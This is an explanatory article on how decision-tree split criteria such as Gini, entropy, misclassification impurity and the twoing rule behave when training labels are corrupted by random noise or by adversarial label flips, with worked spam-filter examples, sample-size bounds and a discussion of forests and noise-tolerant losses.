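# Split criteria for decision trees with corrupted labels, under random noise and under adversarial flips

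## How a decision tree learns from labels, and how labels go wrong

A decision tree classifies an example by applying a series of simple tests to its features. Each result sends the example down one of two branches, and the last branch ends in a predicted class. A tree that filters spam might check whether an email contains a link, then whether it mentions a prize, and then predict spam or legitimate mail. Trees remain common for tabular data, partly because people can read them and partly because the data needs little preparation.

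A learning algorithm picks the questions by counting the class labels that someone has assigned to the training examples. If some of those labels are wrong, the counts are wrong, and the algorithm may pick different questions. How much the errors harm the tree depends on the score that ranks the candidate questions and on where the errors came from. Careless mistakes are scattered among the examples, while an opponent can put errors where they do the most harm.

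### Growing a tree

The usual algorithm builds the tree from the top down, starting with all the training examples in the root node. It lists candidate splits, each consisting of a feature and a threshold. Examples at or below the threshold go to the left child, and the others go to the right. In the simplest version, every value of a feature that occurs in the data serves as a threshold for that feature. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) gives pseudocode for this version. The algorithm scores all the candidates, keeps the best one, and repeats the procedure in each child with only the examples that reached it. It never revises an earlier split. If no candidate scores above zero, or the node reaches another limit such as a maximum depth, the node becomes a leaf and predicts the majority class of its training examples.

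The score is usually based on impurity, which measures how mixed the classes at a node are. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, give the common formulas for two classes. In these formulas, p is the share of positive examples at the node and q = 1 − p is the share of negative ones.

- Gini impurity is 2pq, the chance that two random draws from the node have different classes.
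- Entropy is −p log p − q log q. With logarithms to base 2 it comes out in bits.
- Misclassification impurity is min(p, q), the share of training examples that the node would get wrong as a leaf.

All three are zero at a pure node and largest at an even mix. If a split sends a fraction a of the examples to the left, its gain is

gain = G(node) − [a · G(left) + (1 − a) · G(right)],

where G is whichever impurity the algorithm uses. The split with the largest gain wins.

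The twoing rule scores a split without an impurity function. Let a be the share of examples sent to the left child, and let r and s be the shares of positive examples in the left and right children. With two classes, the rule maximises a(1 − a) · [|r − s| + |(1 − r) − (1 − s)|]² / 4, which simplifies to a(1 − a)(r − s)². The Gini gain is 2a(1 − a)(r − s)², twice the twoing score, so both criteria rank two-class splits in the same order.

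Suppose a node holds twenty emails, ten of them spam. Ten emails contain a link, and eight of those are spam, as are two of the ten without a link. Six emails mention a prize, and all six are spam, as are four of the other fourteen. The Gini impurity of the node is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Splitting on the link gives two children with impurity 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 each, so the gain is 0.18. Splitting on the prize gives a pure child with impurity 0 and a mixed one with impurity 2 × 4/14 × 10/14 ≈ 0.408. The mixed child holds 70% of the emails, so the weighted impurity is about 0.286. The gain is therefore about 0.214, so a tree that uses Gini impurity would choose the prize split over the link split.

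| Criterion | Score of the link split | Score of the prize split |
|---|---|---|
| Gini gain | 0.180 | 0.214 |
| Entropy gain (bits) | 0.278 | 0.396 |
| Misclassification gain | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Twoing rule | 0.090 | 0.107 |

Misclassification impurity gives the two splits the same score because each would misclassify four emails. The score does not reflect that one split makes one child completely pure.

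The root splits on whether an email mentions a prize, and the six that mention one form a leaf that predicts spam. The algorithm then splits the other fourteen on whether they contain a link. Six contain one, and four of those are spam. The eight without a link are all legitimate. The finished tree blocks any email that mentions a prize or contains a link.

### Pruning, leaf size and forests

A fully grown tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. Stopping early can miss good splits, because a split with almost no gain may make a very good one possible beneath it. Pruning instead lets the tree grow large first, then replaces a subtree with a leaf wherever this reduces accuracy little or not at all, often as measured on examples held back from training. If the same people labeled those examples, pruning relies on labels with the same kind of mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues leave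 pruning out of their analysis for simplicity.

The minimum leaf size is the smallest number of training examples that a leaf may hold, and the algorithm rejects any split that would leave fewer on either side. If the minimum is one, the tree can keep splitting until a leaf holds a single example, and that leaf predicts the example's label even if it is wrong. With a minimum of 50, every prediction is based on at least 50 labels, but the tree cannot give a separate leaf to a group of 20 examples, even if they really differ from the rest.

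A random forest is a set of randomised trees that vote. In the version Leo Breiman published in 2001, each tree grows on a random resample of the data, and each node considers only a random subset of the features, which keeps the trees from being copies of one another. If every tree has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of N trees has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N. Adding trees shrinks the part divided by N and leaves ρσ² where it was. A resample drawn with replacement, as large as the original data, contains any given example about 63% of the time, so a single wrong label reaches most of the forest. Ghosh and colleagues also consider a purely random forest, which draws its features and thresholds with no regard to the labels at all. (Gradient boosting, the other common way to combine trees, grows them in sequence, each one fitted to reduce the errors of those before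 it.)

### Where a wrong label can act

A given split sends each example left or right based on its features alone, so corrupted labels change only the class counts on each side. The tree-building algorithm uses those counts to rank splits, decide when to stop splitting, and take the vote in each leaf. In a purely random forest, corrupted labels can affect only the vote.

Two of the spam messages among the twenty emails mention a prize but contain no link. Suppose both are mislabelled "legitimate". The Gini gain of the prize split drops from 0.214 to 0.061, while that of the link split rises from 0.18 to 0.32, so the link now goes to the root. The ranking also reverses under entropy and the twoing rule, and misclassification impurity, which tied the two splits before, now gives the link a gain of 0.3 and the prize 0.1. One of the two flips is enough to reverse the Gini ranking. A change at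 the root can affect the rest of the tree because the root determines which examples reach every node below it. In a realistic dataset, however, the root split is based on thousands of examples, so one flip will seldom overturn it. Calzavara and colleagues point out that a flip is more likely to overturn a split further down the tree, where each split rests on fewer examples.

The corrupted labels also change where the tree stops growing. The ten emails without a link are now all labeled legitimate, so no split of them has any gain, and the algorithm makes a leaf. With the true labels, two of the ten would be spam, and a split on the prize feature would separate them perfectly from the other eight. The finished tree lets through every prize message without a link, all of which the tree grown on true labels would have blocked.

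A wrong label can also keep a tree growing when it should have stopped. One wrong label makes an otherwise pure node impure, so the algorithm can split it again, and the Gini gain is positive for any split whose children differ at all in their class shares. The tree then grows extra branches to separate the mislabeled examples. Ghosh and colleagues cite 1999 work by Brodley and Friedl in which label noise made trees larger. Misclassification impurity gives a positive gain for fewer splits. Among the ten emails with a link, eight spam and two legitimate, a split on the prize has a Gini gain of 0.053 but a misclassification gain of zero, because both children would still have a spam majority. A limit on depth or on the number of examples in a node doesn't use the labels, so wrong labels can affect where it stops the tree only by changing the splits higher up.

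Even if every split is right, flipped labels can make a leaf predict the wrong class. In a leaf with m examples of the majority class and l of the minority, this takes more than (m − l)/2 flips among the majority examples. A leaf with a single example needs one flip, and a pure leaf of 50 needs 26, since 25 only produce a tie. This is the simplest reason to expect a larger minimum leaf size to help, though it protects the leaf's majority vote and does not directly improve the ranking of splits.

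### Errors that nobody chose

Label noise means training labels that differ from the true class. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) traces human labelling errors to difficult items, lasting tendencies of particular annotators, and passing conditions such as fatigue or distraction. The standard noise models omit these causes and specify only what the probability of an error depends on.

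Under symmetric noise, every label flips with the same probability η, regardless of the example or its class. With K classes, each of the K − 1 wrong labels has probability η/(K − 1). A crowd worker who occasionally clicks at random produces roughly this kind of noise.

Under class-conditional noise, the flip probability depends on the true class but not on the features, so a two-class problem has two flip rates. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, write the general case as a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i receives label j. Fraud records are a plausible example, because undetected frauds stay in the books as honest payments, while few honest payments are labeled "fraud". However, the model fits only if all frauds are equally hard to detect, which is doubtful.

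Under feature-dependent noise, also called instance-dependent or non-uniform noise, the flip probability may vary from one example to the next within a class. There is good evidence that human errors follow this pattern. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid crowd workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes, with three workers per image. Single labels were wrong 17 to 18% of the time, and a majority vote of the three reduced the error rate to 9.03%. Workers confused trucks and automobiles far more often than most other pairs. A matrix of class-conditional rates could represent that difference between pairs, but Wei and colleagues also found, with statistical tests, that the errors depended on the particular image.

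The pattern of label errors can matter as much as their number. Islam and colleagues produced feature-dependent noise by degrading inputs, for example with blur or missing values, and having a pool of classifiers label them. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels then failed in ways they did not under comparable levels of noise from fallible raters. Those methods train neural networks, so the result does not transfer directly to trees, but it is a reason to be careful with claims of robustness based only on symmetric noise.

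### Errors that someone chose

In all of these models, chance decides which labels flip. Adversarial label flips are instead chosen by an attacker, who can change up to k training labels but not the features. The attack budget is k, or k as a share of the training set. In the most cautious version of the model, the attacker knows the data, the algorithm and its settings. If two of the twenty emails have their labels flipped at random, there is a 1 in 190 chance that they are the two prize messages without a link, whereas an attacker can choose those two every time.

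Attackers can often supply labels through user feedback. Calzavara and colleagues give the example of a rogue mailbox whose owner marks spam as legitimate to mislead a filter trained on user reports. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reported that spammer groups regularly tried to skew Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He names a linear model and a deep-learning model as classifiers in that filter, but false reports would corrupt a tree's training labels in the same way.

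Attacks on training data also differ in their aim. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates availability attacks, which degrade a model on all inputs, from targeted attacks, which violate its integrity by changing the prediction for a few chosen inputs. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues pursued both aims against the SpamBayes filter, using crafted messages rather than flipped labels. With access to only 1% of the training messages, they could make the filter useless, and a more focused attack kept victims from receiving specific emails. NIST notes that label flipping may need a large share of the data to lower overall accuracy. Getting one particular input misclassified is easier, because a few examples with the desired label may be enough. Such an attack is also harder to notice, since overall accuracy stays much the same, whereas routine performance monitoring usually reveals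 an availability attack.

People also use "targeted" loosely, for any attack in which someone chooses which labels to flip rather than flipping them at random. In that sense, an availability attack with carefully chosen flips is targeted too, although it aims at no particular input. The distinction matters because a defence that preserves overall accuracy may not protect the single prediction an attacker cares about.

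Robustness to corrupted labels is different from robustness to changed features at test time, where the training labels are correct and an attacker alters an input so that the tree misclassifies it. The phrase "robust splitting criterion" often refers to the second property, as in Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*.

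## What theory proves about random label noise

Ghosh and colleagues call a split criterion noise-tolerant if it ranks the same split first on noisy labels as on true ones. They prove that Gini gain, misclassification gain and the twoing rule are noise-tolerant for two classes with symmetric noise, and they give an example in which entropy is not. The proof assumes so much data that the share of flipped labels in every group of examples is exactly the noise rate η. In the version published in 2017, they claim robustness only "under some assumptions". A growing tree divides its data at every split, so the assumption becomes less accurate with depth. An important practical question is therefore how large a node must be for the theorem to describe it well.

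### Why symmetric noise keeps the ranking

Take a group of examples in which a share p truly belongs to the positive class. After the noise, the examples with a positive label are the positives that kept theirs, (1 − η)p, plus the negatives that lost theirs, η(1 − p). Together they make up a share

p′ = (1 − 2η)p + η.

Random label noise pulls the share of positive labels in a group towards one half. At 30% noise, a group that is entirely positive looks 70% positive, and one that is 20% positive looks 38% positive. If p is the true share, p′ the noisy share and η the noise rate, then p′ − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½). When η is below one half, p′ is on the same side of one half as p, so the majority vote in a leaf still gives the true majority label.

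The negative share q changes in the same way, and multiplying the two gives the noisy Gini impurity:

2p′q′ = (1 − 2η)² · 2pq + 2η(1 − η).

The last term is the same for the parent and both children. The gain is the parent's impurity minus a weighted average of the children's impurities. The weights add up to one, so the last term cancels, leaving the true gain times (1 − 2η)².

Misclassification impurity becomes (1 − 2η) · min(p, q) + η. The constant η cancels in the gain, as before, so the gain shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η. The twoing score depends on the squared difference between the children's positive shares and on the fraction a of examples that goes left. Flips don't change the features, so a stays the same and the score shrinks by (1 − 2η)², as Gini gain does.

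| Flip rate η | Share of misclassification gain that remains | Share of Gini gain and twoing score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Random label noise reduces the score of every candidate split at a node by the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change. This holds even above 50% noise, where most labels are wrong, although every leaf would then predict the wrong class. At exactly 50%, the labels carry no information and every gain is zero.

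If clean and noisy labels give the same root split, the same examples reach each child, and the argument applies again there. Whether the whole trees match also depends on when they stop growing. A limit on depth or node size stops both trees in the same place. So does a rule that stops when no split has a positive gain, because noise multiplies the gain and a zero gain stays zero. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that, with enough data, the algorithm learns the same tree from noisy labels as from clean ones. They assume that each node has a single best split or that a fixed rule breaks ties.

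Another of their formulas suggests that pruning need not spoil the result. A classifier with error rate R on true labels has an error rate of (1 − 2η)R + η on noisy ones. At 30% noise, a true error of 5% becomes 32% and a true error of 10% becomes 34%, so the better tree still has the lower measured error. Pruning that compares a subtree with a single leaf on held-out examples would therefore make the same choices, given enough of those examples, but in this example it would have to detect a difference of two percentage points instead of five.

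The algebra also extends to more than two classes, at least for Gini gain. With K classes, symmetric noise multiplies each class share by 1 − ηK/(K − 1) and adds the same constant to each. This multiplies the Gini gain by the square of that factor. For ten classes at 40% noise, the factor is about 0.56, compared with 0.2 for two classes, because the wrong labels are spread over nine classes and each is less likely to outnumber the right one.

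Under the theorem, training on noisy labels gives the same tree as training on clean labels, even if that tree is poor. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the greedy algorithms they study are not proven to approach the best possible classifier, however much data they get.

### Where entropy changes its mind

The counterexample for entropy compares two splits of one node. Scaled to 1,000 examples, 300 of them positive, the two splits are as follows.

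- Split A sends 500 examples left, 50 of them positive, and 500 right, 250 of them positive.
- Split B sends 300 examples left, 3 of them positive, and 700 right, 297 of them positive.

| Criterion | A, true labels | B, true labels | A, 40% noise | B, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy gain (bits) | 0.147 | 0.169 | 0.0047 | 0.0042 |
| Gini gain | 0.080 | 0.072 | 0.0032 | 0.0029 |
| Misclassification gain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

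Entropy ranks B higher on the true labels and A higher on the noisy ones, while Gini ranks A higher on both. Misclassification gain is zero for both splits on either set of labels, because neither split produces a child with a positive majority. Its noise tolerance here means only that the two splits stay tied.

Split B scores higher than A under entropy on clean labels because only 1% of the examples in its left child are positive. The entropy curve is extremely steep near zero, so a small increase in the purity of a nearly pure child raises the gain a lot. At 40% noise this advantage disappears, because every child looks between 40% and 60% positive, and B's left child goes from 1% to 40.2%. In that range the entropy curve is almost a parabola, which is the exact shape of the Gini curve, so entropy ranks splits almost as Gini does. The ratio of A's gain to B's is 1.11 under Gini at any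 noise level, while under entropy it rises from 0.87 on clean labels to 1.11 at 40% noise.

Noise well below 40% can also reverse the order. At 10%, A leads B by 0.0848 bits to 0.0841. But Ghosh and colleagues tried a large number of splits and found such reversals rare. They expect them mainly where a child node has almost no examples of one class.

A reversal also doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy much. A and B are both sensible splits, and splits below the root can recover much of what the root split missed. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant*, prove guarantees for all impurity-based algorithms, including the classic entropy-based ones. So "not noise-tolerant" in the sense of Ghosh and colleagues means only that noise may change the chosen split.

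### When one class has more errors than the other

Under class-conditional noise, let α be the probability that a positive example gets a negative label and β the probability of the opposite error. To see what this does to Gini gain, it helps to derive the two-class formula given earlier, in which r and s are the positive shares in the left and right children. The parent's share is p = ar + (1 − a)s, and the gain is

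2[p(1 − p) − a · r(1 − r) − (1 − a) · s(1 − s)].

The terms without squares cancel, leaving 2[ar² + (1 − a)s² − p²]. Substituting for p gives

gain = 2a(1 − a)(r − s)².

The noise turns r into (1 − α − β)r + β, and does the same to s. The β terms cancel in the difference r − s, so the gain of every split shrinks by the same factor, (1 − α − β)². The ranking of splits therefore stays the same unless α + β = 1. Choosing the best split doesn't require knowing α or β, and the same is true of the twoing rule. With α = 40% and β = 20%, for example, the factor is 0.16, so the gain of split A falls from 0.080 to 0.0128 and that of split B from 0.072 to 0.0115.

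Ghosh and colleagues are more cautious about class-conditional noise. They expect their analysis to extend to it if the two noise rates are known or can be estimated reliably, but they think robustness is difficult to establish for impurity-based criteria when the rates are unknown. For two-class Gini gain, the algebra above establishes robustness without the rates. Their caution is still right for impurity criteria in general, because misclassification gain can fail.

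Suppose a node holds 100 emails, 50 of them spam. The first split makes two groups of 50, one with 40 spam emails and the other with 10, for a misclassification gain of 0.3. The second split isolates 20 emails that are all spam and leaves 80 with 30 spam, for a gain of 0.2. Now suppose 40% of the spam in each group is mislabeled as legitimate, while all legitimate emails keep their correct labels. The groups in the first split are now labeled 48% and 12% spam. Both have a legitimate majority, as the parent does, so the gain is zero. The group of 20 is still labeled 60% spam, so the second split has a gain of 0.04. Misclassification gain now ranks the second split higher, while Gini gain still ranks the first higher, by 0.065 to 0.045.

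The same shift damages the vote in the leaves, whichever criterion chose the splits. For α and β below one half, a leaf votes positive only if its true positive share exceeds

(½ − β) / (1 − α − β).

With α = 40% and β = 20%, this threshold is 75%. A leaf that is 70% positive looks 48% positive under the noisy labels, so it predicts the wrong class. Anyone who knows the two rates can correct the vote by predicting positive when the noisy positive share is above (1 − α + β)/2, which is 40% here. If the rates are unknown, the tree may find all the right splits and still mislabel every leaf whose true positive share is between 50% and 75%.

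In a pure leaf, where all the examples truly belong to one class, the majority vote stays correct as long as both flip rates are below one half, since a rate of 40% still leaves 60% of the labels correct. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the vote also survives noise whose rate varies from example to example, provided that the rate is below one half for each example. Their trials with 40% and 20% noise used perfectly separable data, where a good tree has only pure leaves, so those trials were unlikely to reveal a shifted threshold.

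Learning theorists often call symmetric noise "random classification noise". They call noise "Massart noise" when the flip rate varies by example but stays below a fixed limit under one half. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) surveys results for both kinds of noise and distinguishes such noise from poisoning attacks.

For split selection, feature-dependent noise is the hard case. The algebra works because the same formula transforms the shares in both children. If the flip rate differs between the two sides of a split, it no longer does, and noise can create a gain where none existed. Suppose that 10% of the examples are positive on both sides of an even split, so the split is useless. If 30% of the labels on the left flip and none on the right do, the left side looks 34% positive, and the Gini gain rises from zero to 0.029. More data will not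 help, because this gain is there in the limit too. Human labelling errors do depend on the item, as Wei and colleagues found for images, so this gap in the theory covers a lot of real data. (An attacker can produce the same imbalance on purpose, by putting all the flips on one side.)

### How many examples a leaf needs

With finite data, a leaf can lose its true majority to bad luck. Let ρ be the difference between its true positive and negative shares, so that a leaf with 60% in one class has a margin of 0.2. In a leaf with n examples the majority class leads by ρn labels. Each flip in the majority reduces that lead by two and each flip in the minority adds two, so the expected lead after noise is (1 − 2η)ρn. The vote fails only if the actual flips fall short of that expectation by the whole lead. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random quantities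 strays from its average, puts the probability at no more than exp(−nρ²(1 − 2η)²/2). Solving for n gives Lemma 7 of Ghosh and colleagues. The vote is right with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / [ρ²(1 − 2η)²].

A leaf with a margin of 0.2 and 30% noise needs about 936 examples for a 5% chance of failure. The table gives the requirement for other leaves at the same chance of failure.

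| True class shares in the leaf | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 9 | 17 | 37 | 150 |
| 80% / 20% | 26 | 46 | 104 | 416 |
| 60% / 40% | 234 | 416 | 936 | 3,745 |

The margin between the classes in a leaf matters as much as the noise. A pure leaf at 40% noise needs fewer examples to predict its majority class correctly than a 60/40 leaf at 10%. Trees therefore cope better with noise when the classes separate cleanly, and a minimum leaf size tuned on such a problem may be far too small for a harder one. A wrong prediction in a 60/40 leaf also does less harm, since even the correct one would be wrong for 40% of the inputs there.

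The lemma covers one leaf at a time. In a 100-leaf tree like the one in the example, a 5% chance of failure per leaf still allows about five wrong leaves. Replacing 0.05 with 0.0005 in the formula is enough to get all 100 right with 95% probability, but it raises the requirement from 936 to about 2,375 examples per leaf.

Ghosh and colleagues call their bounds loose. For the leaf that needs 936 examples by the lemma, a normal approximation gives about 355.

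### How many examples a split needs

Lemma 8 gives the same kind of guarantee for the ranking of two splits. If their true gains differ by ρ, the better split still ranks higher with probability 1 − δ if n is at least some constant times ln(1/δ) / [ρ²(1 − 2η)²].

The dependence on noise is no worse for Gini gain, even though noise shrinks the gap between the two gains by a factor of (1 − 2η)² and the gap enters the formula squared. The proof relies on the Gini curve being flat around one half. Noise pushes the shares toward that region, where a given sampling error in a share changes the impurity less. The error in each gain therefore shrinks by a factor of about 1 − 2η, which partly compensates for the smaller gap.

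For Gini, the proof shows that the probability that the order changes is at most 12 · exp(−nρ²(1 − 2η)²/72). The gains of A and B differ by 0.0079, so at 30% noise, with a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 39 million examples at the node. The bound is loose because the proof requires all the class shares, in the parent and in the children of both splits, to be accurate at once, and then adds up the worst possible errors. If one instead treats the errors in the two gains as independent and approximately normal, about 70,000 examples are enough.

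Even 70,000 examples is a lot for a node below the top of a tree. But A and B have nearly the same Gini gain, so confusing them loses little of it at this node. Distinguishing A from a split unrelated to the class matters more. The formula gives about 385,000 examples for that, while a normal approximation gives about 290. The lemma is therefore useful for showing how the required number of examples grows as noise increases or the gap narrows, but of little use for deciding how much data to collect.

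### Gains that arise by chance

A split unrelated to the class should have zero Gini gain. In a finite sample, its gain is almost always positive because the class proportions in the two children differ slightly by chance, and any difference produces a positive gain. Strobl, Boulesteix and Augustin (2007) calculated the average size of this chance gain in *Unbiased split selection for classification trees based on the Gini Index*.

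Their argument starts from the fact that a sample tends to look purer than the population it came from. A single draw, for instance, always looks completely pure. If the true impurity is G = 2p(1 − p), the impurity measured on n examples is too low by G/n on average. The left child holds a · n examples, where a is the fraction sent left, so its measured impurity is too low by G/(a · n). Weighting by a turns this back into G/n. The right child contributes another G/n. The weighted impurity of the children is therefore too low by 2G/n and that of the parent by only G/n, and the difference appears as a gain:

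expected gain of a useless split = 2p(1 − p)/n.

The value does not depend on the position of the split. Strobl (2005), in *Statistical Sources of Variable Selection Bias in Classification Tree Algorithms*, had derived the same value and noted that it agrees with earlier work by Dobra and Gehrke.

Neither work is about label noise, but noise makes the problem much worse. It shrinks the true gains, while the chance gains stay about the same or grow slightly because the labels look more evenly mixed. On clean labels, split A has a true gain of 0.080. In a smaller node of n examples with the same proportions, a useless split has an expected gain of 0.42/n, which exceeds 0.080 only if the node has five examples or fewer. At 40% noise, A's gain falls to 0.0032 and the useless split's expected gain rises to 0.497/n, which is larger than A's in any node with fewer than about 155 examples. A tree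 with 20,000 training examples and perfectly even splits reaches nodes of about that size after seven levels.

This comparison slightly overstates the danger, because chance also raises A's measured gain by nearly the same amount. In a node of 155 examples, the measured gain averages about 0.0064 for A and about 0.0032 for a useless split. Because both gains vary around their averages, a useless split can still score higher than A. Under a normal approximation, a single useless split does so about 36% of the time, and at least one of ten independent useless splits does so about 78% of the time. With clean labels, this would almost never happen, even with ten.

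Real nodes have many more than ten candidate splits. For a continuous feature with no repeated values, the algorithm tries all n − 1 possible thresholds. Strobl and colleagues treat this as a problem of multiple comparisons, like running many statistical tests and reporting the best one. Neighbouring thresholds produce similar splits, so the tries aren't independent, but a useless feature with more thresholds is still more likely to be chosen by chance. They proposed ranking features by a p-value, the probability that the best threshold of a useless feature would reach a gain at least as large as the one observed. They designed it to stop trees from favouring features with many missing values. Under symmetric or class-conditional noise, a useless feature stays useless, so the p-value should still be valid, although noise would make good features harder to detect.

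In a finite sample, chance gains also usually keep the noisy tree from stopping where the clean one would. With unlimited data, a region whose examples all truly belong to one class has the same share η of flipped labels everywhere, so no split has any gain and the tree stops. According to a theorem in *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels* (2023), a tree that uses Gini or entropy and splits until there is no gain stops only if, for every possible split, both children have the same label distribution as the parent. This rarely happens in a finite sample with scattered errors, so the tree keeps splitting until its leaves are far too small for the majority vote to correct the wrong labels. Relying on the theorem for unlimited data in practice therefore requires an additional safeguard, the simplest of which is a minimum leaf size.

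*Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) similarly describes current theory as showing that standard Gini-type splits are robust to symmetric noise in large datasets, but that label changes can still substantially change a tree's structure.

### What a forest averages away

Ghosh and colleagues extend their result to random forests. In a purely random forest, label noise doesn't change the majority vote at each leaf, given enough data. In an ordinary forest, noise doesn't change how splits rank within each random subset of features, for the same reason as in a single tree. If every tree is the same as it would be with clean labels, the whole forest is too.

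With limited data, forests should do better than single trees because averaging reduces variance. By the variance formula for forests, the average of 100 trees with a correlation of 0.3 has about 31% of the variance of one tree. In the small node with split A and ten useless splits, a single tree would choose A only about 22% of the time, but it would choose each useless split only about 8% of the time. If the trees chose independently, A would be the most common choice, and the effects of the useless splits would partly cancel.

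But the trees are not independent, because their resamples all come from the same training set. If the flipped labels happen to make a useless feature look informative in that set, they do so in most of the resamples too, and adding trees cannot remove the resulting error.

Averaging also doesn't reverse the shrinkage in gain. At 40% noise, split A offers a gain of 0.0032 in every tree, since every resample comes from labels with the same error rate. In the first version of their paper, Ghosh and colleagues wrote that bagging, the practice of growing each tree on a resample, provides the large-sample effect that their theory requires. This can be true only of the combined vote. A resample contains just 63% of the distinct examples, so each tree has less information than a tree grown on all the data. Resampling also adds chance variation, which roughly doubles the expected gain of a useless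 split. Making A stand out within a tree requires more examples or cleaner labels.

The same limit applies to a forest's probabilities. At 30% noise, an input that truly has a 90% chance of being positive gets an estimate near 66%, however many trees the forest has. The predicted class is still right, but a bank that acts only on risks above 80% would miss the case. If the trees grow until every leaf is pure, most of them reproduce the label of any given training example, so the forest repeats a wrong label when given the same input again.

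The results for unlimited data thus do not rule out forests that perform poorly. In 2019, *Improving Robustness of Random Forest Under Label Noise* stated that wrong labels can significantly worsen the standard forest's performance, and proposed training it with a noise-tolerant loss function instead.

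## Split criteria designed for noisy labels

A noise-tolerant loss function can also guide the choice of splits, because the common impurity measures are derived from losses. A node's impurity is the smallest average loss that a single prediction for all of its training examples can reach. Changing the loss therefore changes the impurity, and possibly the ranking of splits. This makes it possible to try losses from neural-network research, where most recent work on wrong labels has taken place.

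### From a loss to an impurity

Let p and q be the shares of positive and negative examples in a node, and let v be the probability the node predicts for the positive class. Squared error, summed over the two classes, is 2(1 − v)² for a positive example and 2v² for a negative one. Its average over the node is smallest at v = p, where it equals 2pq, the Gini impurity. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for neural-network classifiers, is −log v for a positive example and −log(1 − v) for a negative one. Its average is also smallest at v = p, where it equals the entropy.

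Absolute error, by contrast, is 2(1 − v) for a positive example and 2v for a negative one, so the average is a straight line in v and is lowest at one end of the range. The best prediction is 100% for the majority class, and the impurity is 2 · min(p, q), twice the misclassification impurity. For the ten emails with a link, eight of them spam, predicting an 80% chance of spam gives an average absolute error of 0.64, while predicting 100% gives 0.40. With squared error, the 80% prediction is better, at 0.32 compared with 0.40 for the 100% prediction.

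The gain of a split is the drop in average loss when the two children get separate predictions, so growing a tree by gain greedily reduces the training loss. Jonathan Wilton and Nan Ye start from this view in *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels*. They point out that several losses invented for neural networks are of no use in trees, because the algorithm has to compute the impurity for every candidate split and these losses have no formula for it.

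### Conservative losses

Wilton and Ye call a loss conservative if, for K classes and some positive constant C, it meets three conditions:

- For any prediction, the losses under the K possible labels add up to at least C(K − 1).
- None of these losses is larger than C.
- A fully confident prediction of the right class has zero loss.

A confident prediction therefore has a loss of exactly C under every label except its own. The first condition also prevents a hedged prediction from having a low loss under all labels at once. Squared error fails this condition because a 50/50 prediction has a loss of 0.5 under either label, for a total of 1, while a confident wrong prediction has a loss of 2. Cross-entropy fails the second condition because it has no upper limit. Absolute error meets all three conditions with C = 2, and the 0–1 loss, which counts wrong predictions, meets them with C = 1.

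Every conservative loss leads to misclassification impurity. For two classes the proof is short. Let x and y be the losses of some prediction on positive and negative examples, and suppose that the positives are in the majority. The average loss is

px + qy = q(x + y) + (p − q)x ≥ qC,

since x + y is at least C and x is not negative. The confident positive prediction has x = 0 and y = C, so it reaches this lower limit. The impurity is therefore C · min(p, q), or C times one minus the largest class share when there are more classes. The constant doesn't affect which split wins, so trees grown with different conservative losses are the same tree.

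Wilton and Ye argue for these losses partly on the basis of predictions. Under a conservative loss, the best prediction is the majority class, which noise often doesn't change, while under squared error or cross-entropy it is the set of class proportions, which any noise distorts. This difference affects predicted probabilities but not the predicted class, because ordinary trees also take a majority vote in each leaf. Wilton and Ye extend the bound on leaf votes to several classes, and the extended bound also holds whichever criterion chose the splits. For instance, with ten classes and 40% noise, a leaf with 60% of its examples in the largest class and 20% in the next needs about 211 examples to keep the chance of a wrong vote below 5%.

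Where the criteria really differ is in when the tree stops growing.

### When a node stops splitting

Suppose the algorithm turns a node into a leaf when no split has a positive gain. Wilton and Ye prove that, with a conservative loss, this happens exactly when every split leaves the node's majority class in the majority on both sides. Misclassification gain is the number of training errors that a split corrects, divided by the number of examples at the node, so it is zero when both children predict the same class as the parent. With Gini or entropy, the algorithm rarely stops splitting under this rule.

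Splits A and B from the counterexample to entropy both have zero misclassification gain. If they are the only candidates, the node becomes a leaf that predicts "negative" and misclassifies its 300 positives, although both splits have a sizeable Gini gain.

With clean labels, this can reduce accuracy. Suppose a third test is true for all 500 examples in A's left child and for exactly the 250 positives in A's right child. Used at the top, it separates the examples into one group of 300 positives and 450 negatives and another of 250 negatives, which corrects no errors either. But A followed by this test corrects 250 of the 300 errors. A tree that uses Gini impurity finds this pair, since A has the largest gain at the node and the third test then separates the right child perfectly. A tree that uses misclassification impurity does not. Breiman and colleagues predicted such underfitting on clean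 data in 1984, and Wilton and Ye observed it at low noise rates. On Covertype, a large set of forest-cover records, a single tree trained with clean labels reached 77% accuracy with misclassification impurity and 95% with Gini.

With heavy noise, stopping early is often the right decision, because it keeps the leaves large enough to outvote the errors.

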